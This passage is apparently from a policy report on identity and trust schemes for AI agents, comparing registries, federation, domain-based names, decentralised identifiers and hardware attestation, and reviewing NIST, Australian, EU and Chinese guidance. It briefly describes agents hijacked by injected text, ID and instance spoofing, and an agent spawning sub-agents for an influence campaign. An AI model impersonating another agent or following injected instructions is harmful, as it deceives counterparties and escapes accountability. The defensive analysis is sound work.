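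Short-lived credentials would not have solved the problem either, because an intruder who controls an issuer can keep making new ones. Public logs are a better defence if somebody checks them. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that agent IDs that depend on certificate authorities will inherit the weaknesses of those authorities.

### Five ways to organise trust

Proposals for agent identity differ in whom the verifier has to trust and in what that party can confirm.

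| Arrangement | Whom the verifier trusts | What they vouch for | How to revoke an identity | What an attacker must compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central registry | The registry's operator | The agent's key and registered owner | The operator suspends the entry | The registry or its registration check |
| Federation | Each company, for its own agents | That a key belongs to one of the company's agents | The company cancels the credential, or its partners drop the company | The issuer at one company, to forge that company's agents |
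| Names tied to web domains | The domain name system and a registry | That a key belongs to whoever controls the domain | The registry marks the agent as inactive | The domain account or the registry |
| Decentralised identifiers | Nobody, for recognising a returning agent; a separate issuer for anything more | That the same key holder has returned | The holder replaces the key, or the issuer withdraws a credential | The holder's key or the issuer's key |
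| Hardware attestation | The chip's manufacturer | Which software is running, possibly including the model | The verifier stops accepting a software version or chip | The chip's signing key or a flaw in approved software |

In every row, an attacker who steals the agent's own key or takes over its software while it runs can also pass for the agent until someone notices.

**Central registries** are the simplest to run. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (2025) compares five designs and finds that central ones create a single point of failure and tie customers to one supplier. Revocation is easy because only one entry has to change, although stored copies can delay it, as they do under Web Bot Auth. The paper also shows that the categories overlap. For example, the registry for Model Context Protocol servers checks a record in the publisher's own domain.

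In a federation, each company publishes its own issuer's public keys, and its partners accept those keys only for that company's agents. If an intruder breaks into one of 20 members, the other 19 members' identities are still safe. This is much better than letting one issuer vouch for every name, as DigiNotar could.

*Beyond DNS* (2025) describes several registry arrangements as part of NANDA, a proposed index for finding agents. A company can run its own registry and put its compliance and audit staff in charge of credentials. An industry such as healthcare can run one jointly, with accredited bodies certifying what agents can do. A client can also consult several registries and decide which to prefer for a given task.

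Federation suits hospitals and insurers that already have contracts with each other. It works less well for the traveller, because a small hotel may not belong to any federation and existing members may have little reason to admit it. Members also have to agree on how fast to cancel a bad credential. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends short-lived identities, which make quick cancellation less urgent.

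**Names tied to web domains** would be easier for the hotel, since it already has a domain. *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2026) proposes a system that works roughly like this:

1. The hotel asks a registry to list its agent. To check that the hotel controls its domain, the registry has it place a particular value in the domain's records.
2. The registry records the agent's key in a public log and publishes the agent's address, a description of its abilities and a file of evidence about its identity.
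3. When the traveller's agent looks for a hotel, a program called a resolver searches the listings. It removes agents that have expired or become inactive, as well as any from a registry that it doesn't trust.

The resolver gets its list of trusted registries from a body called the Agent Root, so this design also has a central authority. Whoever runs the Agent Root wouldn't decide which hotels to list, but could cut off a whole registry and every agent in it.

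The evidence also depends on the hotel keeping control of its domain. If the hotel forgets to renew the domain and a criminal buys it, the criminal will pass the same check. The public log would show a new key, but honest companies also replace their keys.

Decentralised identifiers reveal nothing about a stranger, so the verifier also needs a statement from someone it trusts. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* gives the example of an agent that advertises itself as a financial adviser. Under the proposed system, other agents would find it listed as one only if it had a signed credential from a recognised financial authority. That authority is the root of trust, and someone still has to decide which authorities count. This is better than a single registry for everything, because a financial regulator knows who its licensed advisers are.

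**Hardware attestation** identifies what software is running. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* describes it as tying an identity to a particular code image and platform. A chip computes a hash of the software as it loads, then signs the hash along with a random value from the verifier. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hash with that of the approved software.

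With attestation, the hospital from the earlier example could detect that an insurer had changed its agent's model, provided the hash covered the model's weights. If the insurer rents the model over the internet, its own machines can attest only to the software around the model, and the model's provider would have to attest to the rest. Attestation also can't show who sent the agent. Nor can it show whether injected text has misled the agent, because approved software can still read a malicious email.

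In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract the keys that Intel servers use to sign attestations. The attacker needs physical access to the server. A company that runs its agent on its own servers has that access, and it is also the party whose claims the verifier wants to check. Attestation is more convincing when the agent runs in a large cloud company's data centre, but then the verifier has to trust the cloud company as well.

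Sometimes nobody can vouch for what agents produce. Ko and colleagues describe agents from several vendors that process a patient's encrypted scans and produce an encrypted prescription, which only the patient can read. The patient could change the dose before sending the prescription to a pharmacy. The vendors never saw the readable text, so they can't sign it, and a shared issuer of agent identities wouldn't change that.

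The arrangements work better together. A hospital might use a domain name to establish which insurer is calling, a medical regulator's credential to establish that a physician made the request, and attestation to check the software. No single issuer would know all of this first-hand.

### IDs for AI systems

Most of these arrangements identify a company, a key or a program. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, propose identifying each instance, which is roughly one chat session with one user. Two sessions with the same model can behave very differently if an attacker has hijacked one of them. They compare an instance's ID to an aircraft's tail number, which leads to the records of that one plane as well as to information about its type.

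An ID in their proposal consists of an identifier and attributes, which are any facts that might help someone decide how to deal with the instance. These could include the name of the company running it, safety test results, past incidents and other instances the instance has started. Suppose a user tells an agent to run an influence campaign, and the agent creates a separate agent for each target. If each new agent's ID refers to the original, an investigator who catches one can trace it back.

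For a verifier to trust an ID, Chan and colleagues require at least the following:

1. The ID has arrived unchanged. Otherwise an attacker may have tampered with it on the way.
2. The claimed author really wrote it. Otherwise an attacker may have made up an ID and attributed it to, say, a well-known AI company. They call this ID spoofing.
3. It belongs to the instance that presented it. Otherwise an attacker may have attached a genuine ID to a different agent, which they call instance spoofing.
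4. The verifier trusts the author.

Encrypted connections protect against tampering, and digital signatures protect against ID spoofing if the verifier knows whose key it is using. To counter instance spoofing, Chan and colleagues suggest adapting existing standards that bind information about a file's origin to the file, so that an ID would be bound to the agent's output. None of these techniques gives the verifier a reason to trust the ID's author, who can lie in a signed ID as easily as on a signed agent card.

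Instance IDs would be especially useful after an attack, because an investigator could use them to tell apart agents that share a key. They would help less in stopping an injected instruction in progress, because the hijacked instance would still have a valid ID.

Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments with agent IDs, mainly where agents make payments or contact real people. They want agents without IDs to keep some access to services, though a payment service, for example, might limit how often those agents can act.

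### Surveillance, gatekeeping and open-source developers

An ID that helps investigators can also help anyone who wants to monitor users. If the traveller's agent shows the same identifier to a hotel, a pharmacy and a law firm, the three could combine their records. Chan and colleagues suggest showing sensitive attributes only to certain parties, so that perhaps only a government authority could see the user's name. They concede that whoever receives the name could pass it on, and that a data breach or a legal investigation could expose IDs more widely. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* adds that attackers could use IDs to target particular agents and their users.

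Giving the agent a different identifier at each site would protect the traveller's privacy, but it would also let a dishonest agent leave its bad record behind, much as free name changes do in Friedman and Resnick's model. Letting an issuer or a court connect the identifiers after a serious incident would partly solve this, but the issuer would then hold the information the traveller wanted to keep private.

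Large firms could also use IDs to keep competitors out. If shops accept only IDs from a few well-known companies, a new agent developer needs one of them to vouch for it, and that company may be a competitor. Amazon's dispute with Perplexity shows how a shop's security concerns and commercial interests can both be reasons to block an agent. Letting agents without IDs use services protects newcomers, but it also lets an impostor leave the ID off. Requiring IDs only for risky actions, such as payments, is a reasonable compromise, because a newcomer could still read pages and compare prices.

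Chan and colleagues distinguish between AI systems that a company runs for its users and those that users run for themselves. A company can write the ID for a system it runs, but someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home has no company to do this. The model's developer can't vouch for the instance because it doesn't know the instance exists, and the user could easily remove any software the developer included to create IDs. The user could sign an ID personally, but a stranger would have little reason to trust it.

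This burden depends on what verifiers demand. A domain name costs a few dollars a year and a basic certificate is free, so a hobbyist could afford an ID based on a domain. Requiring paid safety audits or special hardware would exclude many small developers. These objections are therefore strongest against a universal ID with demanding requirements, and weaker for purchases, where customers already identify themselves to their bank.

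### Official guidance

NIST's February 2026 concept paper covers agents inside an organisation, which are the easier part of the problem. Booth and colleagues left out external agents from untrusted sources because they expected organisations to have more control over internal agents and a better view of what they do. Later stages of the work could cover public-facing agents and those that belong to individuals.

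The paper asked for comments by 2 April on several questions, including whether to tie an agent's identity to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries, how to enforce this, and how to issue, update and revoke agents' keys. One standard under consideration was SCIM, which lets an organisation create and remove accounts across many systems automatically. It could help a company withdraw an agent's access to all the systems connected to it at once.

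The planned result was a practice guide with working examples that NIST would build in its laboratories from commercial products. In the meantime, NIST began a series of posts on agent identity with its August post on weak practices. A second, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed on 27 October. The posts give advice that companies are not required to follow.

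The Australian government's August 2026 report covers the agents that NIST left for later. Reid and colleagues sort systems by how much governance their agents share. In the simplest case, one organisation controls every agent. In a federated system, several organisations follow agreed rules, but none can control the others' agents. In an open environment, agents use public infrastructure and no central authority governs them.

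An insurer can act as the root of trust for its own agents and share that job with its partners in a federation, but it can't create a root of trust for the whole internet, which limits the argument for central management. Reid and colleagues list agent identity standards among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies need to fill. Their report makes no policy recommendations and doesn't commit the Australian government to any action.

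### Binding rules

*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) proposes that every agent have a unique, lasting identifier backed by cryptographic proof, and a named person accountable for the agent. It links these requirements to Articles 12 and 17 of the EU's AI Act and to China's Cybersecurity Law. These laws require less than the paper proposes. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to keep automatic logs, and Article 17 requires their providers to have a quality management system. A company could comply with both articles without giving each agent an identity that outsiders can check.

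Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, but not which one. The Act also sets up a public database of high-risk systems. The database lists types of system, not individual copies, so it can't confirm that a particular caller is one of them.

China's rules on labelling AI-generated content, in force since September 2025, require hidden data in a generated file to include the provider's name or code. This can help trace a fake image to the service that made it, but it doesn't authenticate an agent that asks for access to a hospital's records.

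Singapore published a voluntary governance framework for AI agents in January 2026. A California law forbids using a bot to mislead a person about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. That law protects only people, so it doesn't cover an agent that misleads another agent about which company it works for, although ordinary fraud law may still apply to whoever is behind the agent.
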